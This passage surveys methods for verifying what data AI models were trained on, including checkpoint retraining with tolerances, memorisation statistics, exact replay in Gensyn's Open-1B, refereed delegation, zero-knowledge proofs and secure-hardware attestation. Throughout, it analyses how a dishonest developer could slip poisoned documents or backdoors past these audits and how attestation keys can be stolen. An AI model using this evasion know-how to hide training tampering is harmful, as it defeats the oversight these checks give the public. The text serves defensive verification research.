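- An honest developer trains on a dataset *D* and hands over *D*, the settings and the checkpoints. The auditor must accept with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*₁.
- A dishonest developer trains on *D* but declares a different dataset, with whatever settings and checkpoints they can compute to support it. The auditor must reject with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*₂.

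Both *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ must be far below one half. An honest developer can occasionally fail because of rounding noise, so *δ*₁ isn't zero.

Choi and colleagues don't have a method that provably meets this definition. Under it, changing one document in a billion makes a different dataset, and they accept that a practical check will almost certainly miss a change that small. They aim instead to catch developers who lie about a substantial part of the data.

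### Retraining a segment

Let *C*₀, *C*₁, …, *C*ₘ be the saved checkpoints, and call the training between two neighbouring checkpoints a segment. To check segment *i*, the auditor loads *C*ᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared batches and gets a new checkpoint, *Ĉ*ᵢ. The segment passes if

‖*Ĉ*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ‖ / [½(‖*Ĉ*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*C*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ₋₁‖)] < *ε*

where ‖*A* − *B*‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The top of the fraction is the gap between the auditor's result and the developer's. The bottom is the average distance that the weights moved during the segment, so a given gap counts for more when the weights hardly moved.

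Suppose a model has two weights, which start the segment at (0, 0) and end it, according to the developer, at (3, 4).

| Auditor's result | Gap | Average movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.03, 3.96) | 0.05 | 4.99 | 0.01 |
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 5.00 | 0.28 |

With *ε* at 0.05, the first result passes and the second fails. An auditor who gets a failure can retrain the segment several more times to check whether the developer's checkpoint is an outlier.

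The auditor needs a tolerance when comparing weights because rounding errors accumulate. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 updates, then repeated the run from the same starting weights with the same batches. The distance between the two final sets of weights was 0.955 times the distance expected between unrelated models. Turning on the software's deterministic settings reduced this only to 0.569. When they repeated one update at a time from saved checkpoints, the largest error was about 0.001 on the same scale. An auditor can therefore check a run piece by piece, even though repeating the full run would produce very different weights.

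Longer segments need a looser tolerance, which gives a dishonest provider more room to alter the training undetected. *OVIG* measured this for fine-tuning on a 4-billion-parameter model. In every update, the provider also pushed the model towards a chosen wrong answer, as strongly as the check allowed. The attacks targeted answers that the model was already close to changing. None succeeded when the auditor compared weights after every update, but 13% succeeded with 100 updates between comparisons, and all succeeded with 2,000. *OVIG*'s own check compares gradients instead of weights, and the attacks failed against it at every segment length tested. The provider was training only about 25 million of the model's weights, so the percentages may not apply to pretraining, where checkpoints are often 1,000 updates apart.

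### How well a checkpoint fits recent data

Retraining every segment would cost as much as the original run, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test to apply to all of them. They found that a checkpoint predicts the data from the segment just before it unusually well, and that this advantage fades as training continues. For a training sequence *d* and a checkpoint *C*, the memorisation score is

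*M*(*d*, *C*) = average loss on held-out sequences − loss on *d*

and the change over segment *i* is

Δ(*d*, *i*) = *M*(*d*, *C*ᵢ) − *M*(*d*, *C*ᵢ₋₁)

The held-out sequences are the last ones in the order that the seed produces. The developer leaves them out of training and can't choose which ones they are.

Suppose that during a segment the average held-out loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98, while the loss on one declared sequence falls from 3.10 to 3.02. The sequence's memorisation score, which is the average held-out loss minus the sequence's loss, rises from −0.10 to −0.04, a change of 0.06. Measuring against the held-out loss removes the effect of the model's general improvement. The previous checkpoint serves as the reference model that outsiders usually lack.

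The auditor can use these changes to test the declared order. If a segment's data were unrelated to its checkpoint, each sampled sequence would have an even chance of scoring above the median for the whole training set. If 70 out of 100 sequences score above it, the p-value is about 0.00004.

The same scores give an upper limit on data subtraction. Suppose 10% of held-out sequences have a change below some threshold, and 4% of the declared sequences do too. Sequences the developer skipped should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the threshold. Even if every declared sequence below it was skipped, the skipped share could be at most 4% ÷ 10%, or 40%. A high limit doesn't prove that anything is missing, but the auditor can use it to choose which segments to retrain.

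### Experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The run had 18,000 updates and used about 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, so each of the 18 segments contained about 490 million tokens. They also tested published checkpoints of three deduplicated Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but not the mislabelled 2.8-billion-parameter model.

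On average, the memorisation score for a segment of data peaked at the checkpoint saved immediately after the model trained on it. The pattern also appeared in a GPT-2 run with two passes over the data, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the checkpoints with the wrong data order. The pattern was clearer in larger models. In the smallest Pythia model, it became hard to see in small samples late in training, when updates are smaller. For the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the data was enough to show it even near the end of training.

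The researchers then simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | Distance between checkpoints | Memorisation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Sudden jump | Signs of older data vanish at the join |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Forger can avoid a jump | Expected peaks are missing |
| Added data | Unusually large change | No visible difference |
| Subtracted data | Not the main test | Upper limit on subtraction rises |

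A developer can join two training runs, reporting the first half of one and the second half of the other, to hide what the second model learned before the join. In the simulation, the transcript switched runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped there, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data declared for the segments before the switch.

**Interpolated checkpoints.** To avoid the jump, a forger can fill the gap with weighted averages of the two checkpoints on either side. The researchers trained GPT-2 honestly up to the fifth checkpoint and interpolated from there to the final one. They chose the averages so that the held-out loss followed the same curve as in an honest run. The memorisation test still exposed the invented checkpoints, even when it used only 1% of the data. A forger could train each invented checkpoint briefly on the declared data, but that would move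 the weights further and might show up in the distances.

**Added data.** The researchers secretly added data to the first, tenth or last segment, using either 50% more text from OpenWebText or 5% more from a different source, computer code from GitHub. The memorisation tests missed both additions because the model had still trained on all the declared data. *OVIG* found the same weakness in its fine-tuning attack, where the provider succeeded 86% of the time both with no check and with a limit based only on a memorisation score. For GPT-2, the added data produced a suspicious spike in the distance between checkpoints, and retraining the segment confirmed that the declared data produced a different checkpoint. With the smallest Pythia model, retraining also revealed an addition of about 3%.

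**Subtracted data.** In this test, the developer skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. With 1% of the data and 20 random seeds, the upper limit consistently separated honest segments from all three cases for the two larger Pythia models. It was too loose to be useful for the 70-million-parameter model.

If a developer replaces declared documents with secret ones, the training segment still has the normal amount of data, so the distance between its checkpoints may also look normal. To catch the swap, the auditor would have to notice that the declared documents are missing or happen to retrain that segment.

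The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. For each segment, the auditor computes losses for four samples of 1% each: the declared data at the checkpoints before and after, the held-out data, and data from the rest of the run. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%. This excludes retraining, which would add another 5.6% for a single segment in the GPT-2 run.

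### The chance of picking an altered segment

If a developer has altered a fraction *f* of the segments and the auditor retrains *k* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one altered segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

| Altered segments | 10 retrained | 29 retrained | 100 retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 25% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

The last row is for one altered segment in a run of 1,000. Retraining ten segments gives about a 1% chance of finding it, and an auditor who wants a 95% chance would have to retrain 950.

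Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the formula on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. A simulated cheat stopped training early and resubmitted the last real checkpoint for every remaining segment. The auditor retrained ten segments of 50 updates each.

| Share of the run faked | Predicted to pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | At most 3% | 2–4% |
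| 50% | At most 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from one type of network, for which 22 of 45 faked runs passed. In 21 of those, the auditor had not picked a faked segment. In the other, the auditor picked the segment where training had stopped, but the first 35 updates in that segment were genuine. Its error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 for that network, so the segment passed. The formula therefore gives the chance that the auditor picks a faked segment, and whether the auditor then detects the fake depends on the tolerance.

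The auditor also has to keep the choice of segments secret until the developer has committed to the whole transcript. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the auditor announces the choices during training, the developer can safely fake everything after the tenth choice. Each segment must also start from the weights where the previous one ended, and the final segment must end at the released weights. Otherwise, a developer could submit a genuine record of training a different model.

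Choi and colleagues have the auditor retrain every segment that looks suspicious in the tests that need less compute, plus some chosen at random. The random ones are needed because a developer who added secret data to every segment would raise all the distances together, so no single segment would stand out.

### Changes too small to find

Choi and colleagues state that their method doesn't address small additions of data, so it can't yet detect planted backdoors or the use of particular copyrighted works. The 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of one GPT-2 segment. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested on GPT-2 was about 60 times larger.

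If a developer puts 250 such documents in one segment of a 1,000-segment run, an auditor who retrains ten segments has a 1% chance of picking that one. Putting one document in each of 250 segments raises the chance of picking at least one affected segment to 94%, but the auditor would then have to detect the effect of roughly 1,700 tokens among hundreds of millions. A tolerance loose enough to allow for different hardware would probably hide that effect.

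Another gap is that someone could plant a backdoor by editing the finished weights directly. Retraining the last segment wouldn't reveal an edit smaller than the tolerance. Choi and colleagues also suggest that a developer might shrink the spike caused by added data by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the one reported. They hadn't tested whether this would work without harming the model.

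*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem and notes that this protocol can't handle reinforcement learning. The experiments also covered only language models.

The auditor needs hardware that can repeat a segment closely enough, which may be hard to get if the developer used unusual or very expensive machines. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together, so the auditor has to repeat only a short piece. Confidentiality is also a problem, because the auditor sees the data, code and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes retraining in a data centre that both sides trust, so that rival countries could check each other's training runs.

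### Protocols from 2026

Several newer protocols keep the random sampling but change what the developer records and what happens after a failed check. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the checking into the training run itself. The software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, and a hash of the batch. It repeats about 1% of the updates, choosing them at random only after recording their results. Because it repeats one update at a time with the same compiled program, errors don't build up over a long segment. Training a 2-billion-parameter model this way took at most 1.19 times as long as usual.

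In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the software detected added, subtracted and swapped data almost every time at the amounts known to poison a model. It did much better on added data than the statistical tests by Choi and colleagues, which could not detect additions without retraining. However, Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly over the run, which makes sampling more likely to catch it. If the software repeats 1% of all updates, the chance of repeating at least one altered update is 92% when a developer alters 250 updates, but 1% when the developer alters only one. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would fit into one batch of 786,000 tokens, although the experiment doesn't show whether putting them all in one batch would still plant the backdoor.

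The repeated training also runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate the deliberately obscured program they rely on. An auditor who retrains segments elsewhere doesn't need that assumption.

*OVIG* proposes a deposit to make cheating unprofitable even when the chance of detection is low. A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer pays the deposit and loses it if a randomly chosen stretch of the training fails the check. In the paper's example, the required deposit is about $490 if 5% of the run is checked and about $2,440 if 1% is checked. The calculation assumes that the company wants to make money and that its gain from cheating can be estimated. A developer who plants a backdoor in a widely used model may value the backdoor far more than any deposit.

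## Replaying training steps exactly, and proofs that avoid the replay

An auditor who retrains a segment normally has to accept any result close to the developer's checkpoint, so a small false claim about the training can go undetected. This tolerance is needed because computers round almost every result in floating-point arithmetic, so the order of a sum can change its total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the lanes in different orders. Most training software has a deterministic mode that makes results repeatable on one machine, but different kinds of machine can still produce different results. If all machines produced identical results, an auditor could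 compare hashes of the weights instead of measuring the distance between them. A single undeclared document in a replayed update would then change the hash, even if it changed the weights only slightly.

### Fixing the arithmetic

Gensyn trained Open-1B, which it released in September 2026, with its own library of arithmetic operations, called RepOps. The library gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Apple's chips. Donaghy and colleagues describe the rules that make this possible:

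| Where chips differ | Rule in RepOps |
|---|---|
| The order of a long sum | Use one fixed order on every device |
| *a* × *b* + *c*, which a chip may round once or twice | Always round twice |
| Numbers too close to zero to store at full precision | Replace them with zero |
| Random numbers from the same seed | Compute each one from the seed and its position |
| Division by a whole number when averaging | Multiply by a reciprocal calculated in advance |

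When chips differ in ability, RepOps makes them all behave like the least capable one. For example, Apple's graphics processors replace numbers very close to zero with zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an earlier method that leaves the order of the sums alone and tries to remove the differences afterwards. The method carries out each operation with extra digits and then rounds the result. Two chips usually round to the same number, and the trainer records which way to round in borderline cases. The method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA processor for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

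*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced RepOps, objects that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits. It also puts the rounding records at 18 megabytes per update for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a run as long as Open-1B's would need about 1.5 terabytes. The older method was faster, though, taking 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training.

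### Replaying a cluster's work on one machine

Open-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 updates, using 48 H100 processors in six machines. After each update, the software hashed the batch, the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Gensyn provides these hashes, along with a checkpoint for every 100 updates.

To check an update, an auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, rebuilds the batches from the published data stream, and imitates the 48 processors one after another. In the main phase of training, each processor handled 24 sequences in six groups of four. The auditor's machine works through the same groups, adds up the gradients for each processor, and then adds the totals for the eight processors in each machine in numerical order. Finally, it combines the six machines in the same pairs as the cluster did:

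((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6)

Adding the six totals in a row would give the same answer in exact arithmetic but might round differently. Gensyn also had to replace part of NVIDIA's standard communication software, which adds numbers in an order that depends on the cluster. A sum computed on one machine matched that software's result to about one part in 100 billion, which is close enough for almost any other purpose, but even a difference that small changes the hash.

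The replay is slow but needs little memory, because the auditor's machine keeps only a few partial sums in memory and writes the idle ones to disk. Based on Gensyn's speed measurements, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay an update from the main phase. To check update 30,050, an auditor would have to start from checkpoint 30,000 and replay 50 updates, which would take more than 12 hours. Replaying the whole run would take about 2.4 years on one H100, and much longer on a laptop. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check a few updates each.

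### The cost in speed and quality

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with an ordinary PyTorch program that trained the same model design on the same data. The table shows how many tokens each program processed per second.

| Program | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
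| RepOps, mostly 8-bit, with a hash after every update | 40,000 | 169,400 |

Without hashing, the version of RepOps that Gensyn used for Open-1B was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. Hashing added about six seconds to every update, and Gensyn kept it on throughout the released run, so training on six machines was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. At the measured speeds, PyTorch would have trained on the 400 billion tokens in about four days, while Open-1B took 27.8 days of active training. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the graphics processors.

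Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic because exact 16-bit training was even slower. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the software needs a scale that sets the spacing between them. In an early run, the software learned this scale during training, but the scale drifted until rounding errors swamped the weights, and the gradients grew out of control. The usual remedy for unstable low-precision training is to round up or down at random, but an auditor could replay that only if every random choice were reproducible too. Gensyn instead recalculated the scale from the weights at each update.

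The 8-bit model's loss slowly drifted away from the PyTorch version's, and the gap reached about 0.2 by the end of training. Exact replay therefore probably lowered quality as well as adding time. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B after its main pretraining stage. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B, so most of the difference may come from the amount of training. Open-1B did better on one test of school science questions (36.2 against 26.1) and much worse on trivia (30.0 against 50.1).

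### Whether one hash proves the whole run

Like a signed record, one final hash can't prove by itself how a model was trained, although Donaghy and colleagues write that it "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". A developer can hash an invented history as easily as a real one. The hash only commits the developer to an account that auditors then have to test.

If a developer slipped 250 poisoned documents into update 50,000 and declared a clean batch, only an auditor who replayed that update would get the wrong hash. Replays of later stretches would still match because they would start from published checkpoints that already contained the poison's effect. Exact replay removes the tolerance, but it doesn't make random sampling more likely to pick the altered stretch. Open-1B has roughly 810 stretches between checkpoints, so ten randomly chosen replays would include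 the altered one about 1.2% of the time.

To rule out such an alteration, honest auditors have to cover every update. If they chose stretches at random, they would need about 5,900 replays on average to cover all 810, so dividing the stretches among themselves would be more efficient. If 810 auditors took one stretch each, each would need about a day on an H100, or two days for a stretch near the end, where the batches were twice as large. Donaghy and colleagues describe this collective audit but don't report how many updates outsiders have checked, so it is unclear whether Open-1B's whole training run has been audited.

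A count of completed audits would also need protection against cheating. The correct hashes are public, so an auditor could copy one and report a match without replaying anything. A developer could do the same under many false names. Auditors could guard against copying by adding a fresh random value to the training state before hashing it, then comparing their answers. Nobody could compute the new hash without the state.

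Gensyn repeated some of the training because engineering problems split the run into seven parts, each of which restarted from an earlier checkpoint. It compared the hashes of the repeated updates with those of the originals. This is good evidence that the software gives consistent results, but it can't show that the developer was honest, because the same company ran both the original training and the repeats.

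Auditors also have to trust RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. If the library contained hidden code that altered the weights at a certain update, it would alter them in both the original run and the replay, and the hashes would match. An auditor could look for this by running the same update in ordinary PyTorch. Rounding would make the results differ slightly anyway, so the comparison would expose a large alteration but could miss a small one. A second library, written independently to the same rules, would be a much stronger check.

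The last requirement is a manifest that fixes the contents of the corpus. Gensyn's data stream depends on the seed and the corpus manifests, but Donaghy and colleagues don't say whether the manifests contain a hash of each file or document. If the manifests listed only names and sizes, a dishonest host could send auditors the poisoned batches that the developer used and give everyone else a clean corpus to search. Every replay would succeed, and nobody searching the public copy would find the poison. Auditors could guard against this by hashing the files they used and comparing the hashes with those of other people's downloads.

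The start and end of the run are easier to check. An auditor can recompute the starting weights from the published seed to confirm that training didn't begin from another model. For the end of the run, the auditor compares the released weights with the result of the last update.

### Settling a dispute over one operation

If an auditor replays part of a run and gets a different hash, the developer can blame the auditor's machine. Refereed delegation can settle such a dispute without asking a third party to repeat the training. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed a version for ordinary computer programs, which Arun and colleagues adapted to neural networks in *Verde*.

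They have in mind a client who hires two companies to carry out the same training and trusts neither. If the companies return weights with the same hash, the client accepts them. Otherwise the client, or somebody else with modest computing power, acts as referee. In a run of 8,000 updates, for example, the dispute could proceed like this:

1. Each company sends hashes of its training state at 20 evenly spaced points. The hashes agree at update 2,800 and differ at update 3,200.
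2. Both companies repeat those 400 updates and send a hash for every 20. The hashes agree at update 2,940 and differ at update 2,960.
3. They repeat those 20 updates and send a hash for each. The first difference is at update 2,947.
4. Each company lists the operations in that update, such as individual matrix multiplications, with hashes of what went in and what came out. The referee finds the first entry on which the lists disagree.

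The companies have repeated 420 updates, or about 5% of the run, and the referee has only compared short hashes. If the companies list different operations at the point of dispute, the referee looks up which one the agreed program specifies. If they list different inputs, the honest company can use a Merkle tree to prove that its input was part of the state both had accepted, or point to the earlier operation that produced it. The referee has to run the operation only if the companies agree on the input but disagree on the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and the referee can split a large one into smaller pieces.

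Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work but takes more storage. With 100 checkpoints at each stage instead of 20, the companies repeat only about 1% of the run, but the saved weights for a model with 8 billion parameters grow from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The method guarantees the right result if at least one company is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute begins. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's false result. Arun and colleagues therefore want companies that are unlikely to collude or share a data centre. An honest second company also has to repeat all the training, so the client pays for at least two runs. For a published model, the developer has already done one run, and an auditor has to pay for the second, or for as much of it as they want to check.

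Exact arithmetic is essential here because two honest companies with different chips would otherwise disagree constantly. In the 2025 tests for *Verde*, RepOps took 67% longer than PyTorch to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on an A100 processor, and 374% longer on an older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. These slowdowns are much smaller than the twelvefold slowdown Gensyn later measured for 16-bit training on a single machine. The *Verde* tests used 32-bit arithmetic for both programs, whereas the later tests compared RepOps with the fast 16-bit operations that developers normally use, which probably explains most of the difference. The 2025 version worked only on a single graphics processor.

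### Proofs of the training computation

Replay and refereed delegation both require somebody to see the data and repeat some of the training. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the data and weights without revealing them. The developer then produces a proof that a stated computation on the committed data gave the committed weights. An outsider can check this proof without seeing the data or weights and without repeating any of the training.

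Checking can be much faster than computing because a random test can expose an error in a large calculation. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). An outsider picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies each matrix by them instead of by the other matrix:

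- The second matrix turns (1, 3) into (23, 31), and the first turns (23, 31) into (85, 193).
- The claimed product turns (1, 3) directly into (85, 193), so the claim passes.

If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the last step would have given (85, 196), and the check would have failed. For matrices 2,048 numbers wide, the check takes several hundred times fewer multiplications than computing the product. The developer has to commit to the answer before learning the random numbers, since they could otherwise design an error that cancels out. Zero-knowledge proofs apply related tests to a whole computation while keeping its numbers hidden.

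The developer's side takes far more computation. Training an ordinary model produces a vast number of intermediate results, and the developer has to express all of them as equations in whole numbers and commit to them. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements of several earlier systems, including the three below. The times exclude any separate step for making the commitments.

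| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | A simple statistical classifier | 1,000 | 10 minutes in total | 30 seconds |
| ZKAudit | An image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per update | 0.006 seconds |
| Kaizen | An image classifier | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes per update | 0.13 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving the same number of updates as in Open-1B's training would take about 2.3 years, even for a model with less than a hundredth as many weights. A developer could instead prove a random sample of updates, but the chance of catching a small change would then be as low as it is for replay.

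Fine-tuning is a more realistic target. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for proving that a model was produced from public starting weights by running a declared training program on a committed dataset. The system reduces the computation needed by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The developer commits to a manifest of the data with a Merkle tree and proves that each batch came from it, if necessary without revealing which examples were in the batch. The software then combines the proofs for separate updates into one.

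Akgül and colleagues report that proving each update on 2,048 tokens of text takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and an outsider can check it in less than a fifth of a second. To make the proof manageable, the software replaces some functions with approximations, which raised the model's perplexity by 2–3%, making it slightly worse at predicting text. An update in the main phase of Open-1B's training processed about 2,300 times as many tokens and changed all the model's weights, so these figures don't simply scale up to pretraining.

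A proof that covers every update would rule out undeclared data during that training, even if the developer is dishonest, provided that the proof system is secure and its equations correctly describe the declared program. But the proof starts from the public weights, so if the original model contained a backdoor, the fine-tuned model could inherit it and the proof would still be valid. For a published corpus, an outsider also has to confirm that the commitment in the proof matches the public files.

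### Proofs that leave out the training

Some systems with similar names need far less computation because they prove much less. *zkLLMPoT*, whose name stands for a proof of training, proves how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test.

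Because the proof covers only one use of the model, the time it takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed separate operations on artificial numbers and added up the results. Handling a 13-billion-parameter model doesn't make the method an advance on Kaizen for checking training data, because two models with completely different training could have the same loss and pass the same test. If the weights are public, an outsider can calculate the loss directly and doesn't need a proof.

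*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks a model about survival rates at a particular hospital and wants to know that the model learned from that hospital's records. An authority signs a description of the dataset, the developer commits to the weights, and a proof links the model's answer to both without revealing the records. Producing the proof takes less than a second because it doesn't cover every training step.

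Namazi and colleagues say that their method gives statistical guarantees that the model couldn't have reached its state without the claimed data. But a link between a dataset commitment and a model commitment isn't evidence that the model was trained on that dataset. A developer could commit to a medical dataset and to a model that had never trained on it, then link the two. To rule this out, someone trustworthy has to watch the training or check it in another way. The proof then works much like a signed record of the data and weights, but lets both stay secret. It also can't show that the developer used no other data.

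| System | What the proof covers | What a dishonest developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each update of the weights | Train on a declared dataset that contains poison |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* | Each update during fine-tuning | Start from a model with a backdoor |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's loss on chosen text | Train on any data that gives the same loss |
| *ZKPROV* | A link between a model, a signed dataset and an answer | Link the model to data it never used, or leave other data out |

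### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can also provide evidence of which program they ran. They run the program in a sealed area that even the machine's operator can't read or change. As the program loads, the processor hashes its code and signs the hash with a private key tied to that chip. An outsider can then check the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. This is called remote attestation, and NVIDIA has offered it on graphics processors since the H100.

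The signed hash identifies the program but not the documents it reads. Akgül and colleagues warn that secure hardware alone can't resolve a dispute about which data a developer used. To cover the data, the program has to hash every file as it reads it, refuse any file not on the manifest, and add a hash of the finished weights to the signed report. Outsiders need to read the program's code to confirm that it does this. On a cluster like Open-1B's, all 48 processors would have to produce valid reports and protect the messages between them, and the record would have to stay unbroken through every restart.

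Attestation should take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chips train the model as usual. Most of the extra work is encrypting data as it moves between chips and memory. The arithmetic also doesn't have to be exactly reproducible, since nobody has to repeat the calculation. But there is no well-known case of a developer publishing an attested record of the data for a large pretraining run, so the overhead at that scale and the largest practical model size are uncertain.

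The outsider has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone with its signing keys could produce a false report. The chip must also have no exploitable flaws. Namazi and colleagues point to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as timing or memory use. Physical attacks are a bigger concern here, because the developer being checked may own the machines. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing under $1,000, they intercepted traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted signing keys from Intel's and AMD's secure systems. Someone with such a key can forge a report for a program that never ran in the sealed area. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine NVIDIA's attestation, which relies on a secure main processor.

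Training in a data centre that the developer doesn't control would make this kind of tampering harder, but the outsider would then have to trust the data centre's operator. The outsider could also collect evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May 2026 at which more than 100 researchers and engineers considered ways to verify AI development, including analog sensors, secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and repeated computation. A power sensor, for example, might show that the chips had worked for longer than the developer declared, but it couldn't identify the documents they had processed.
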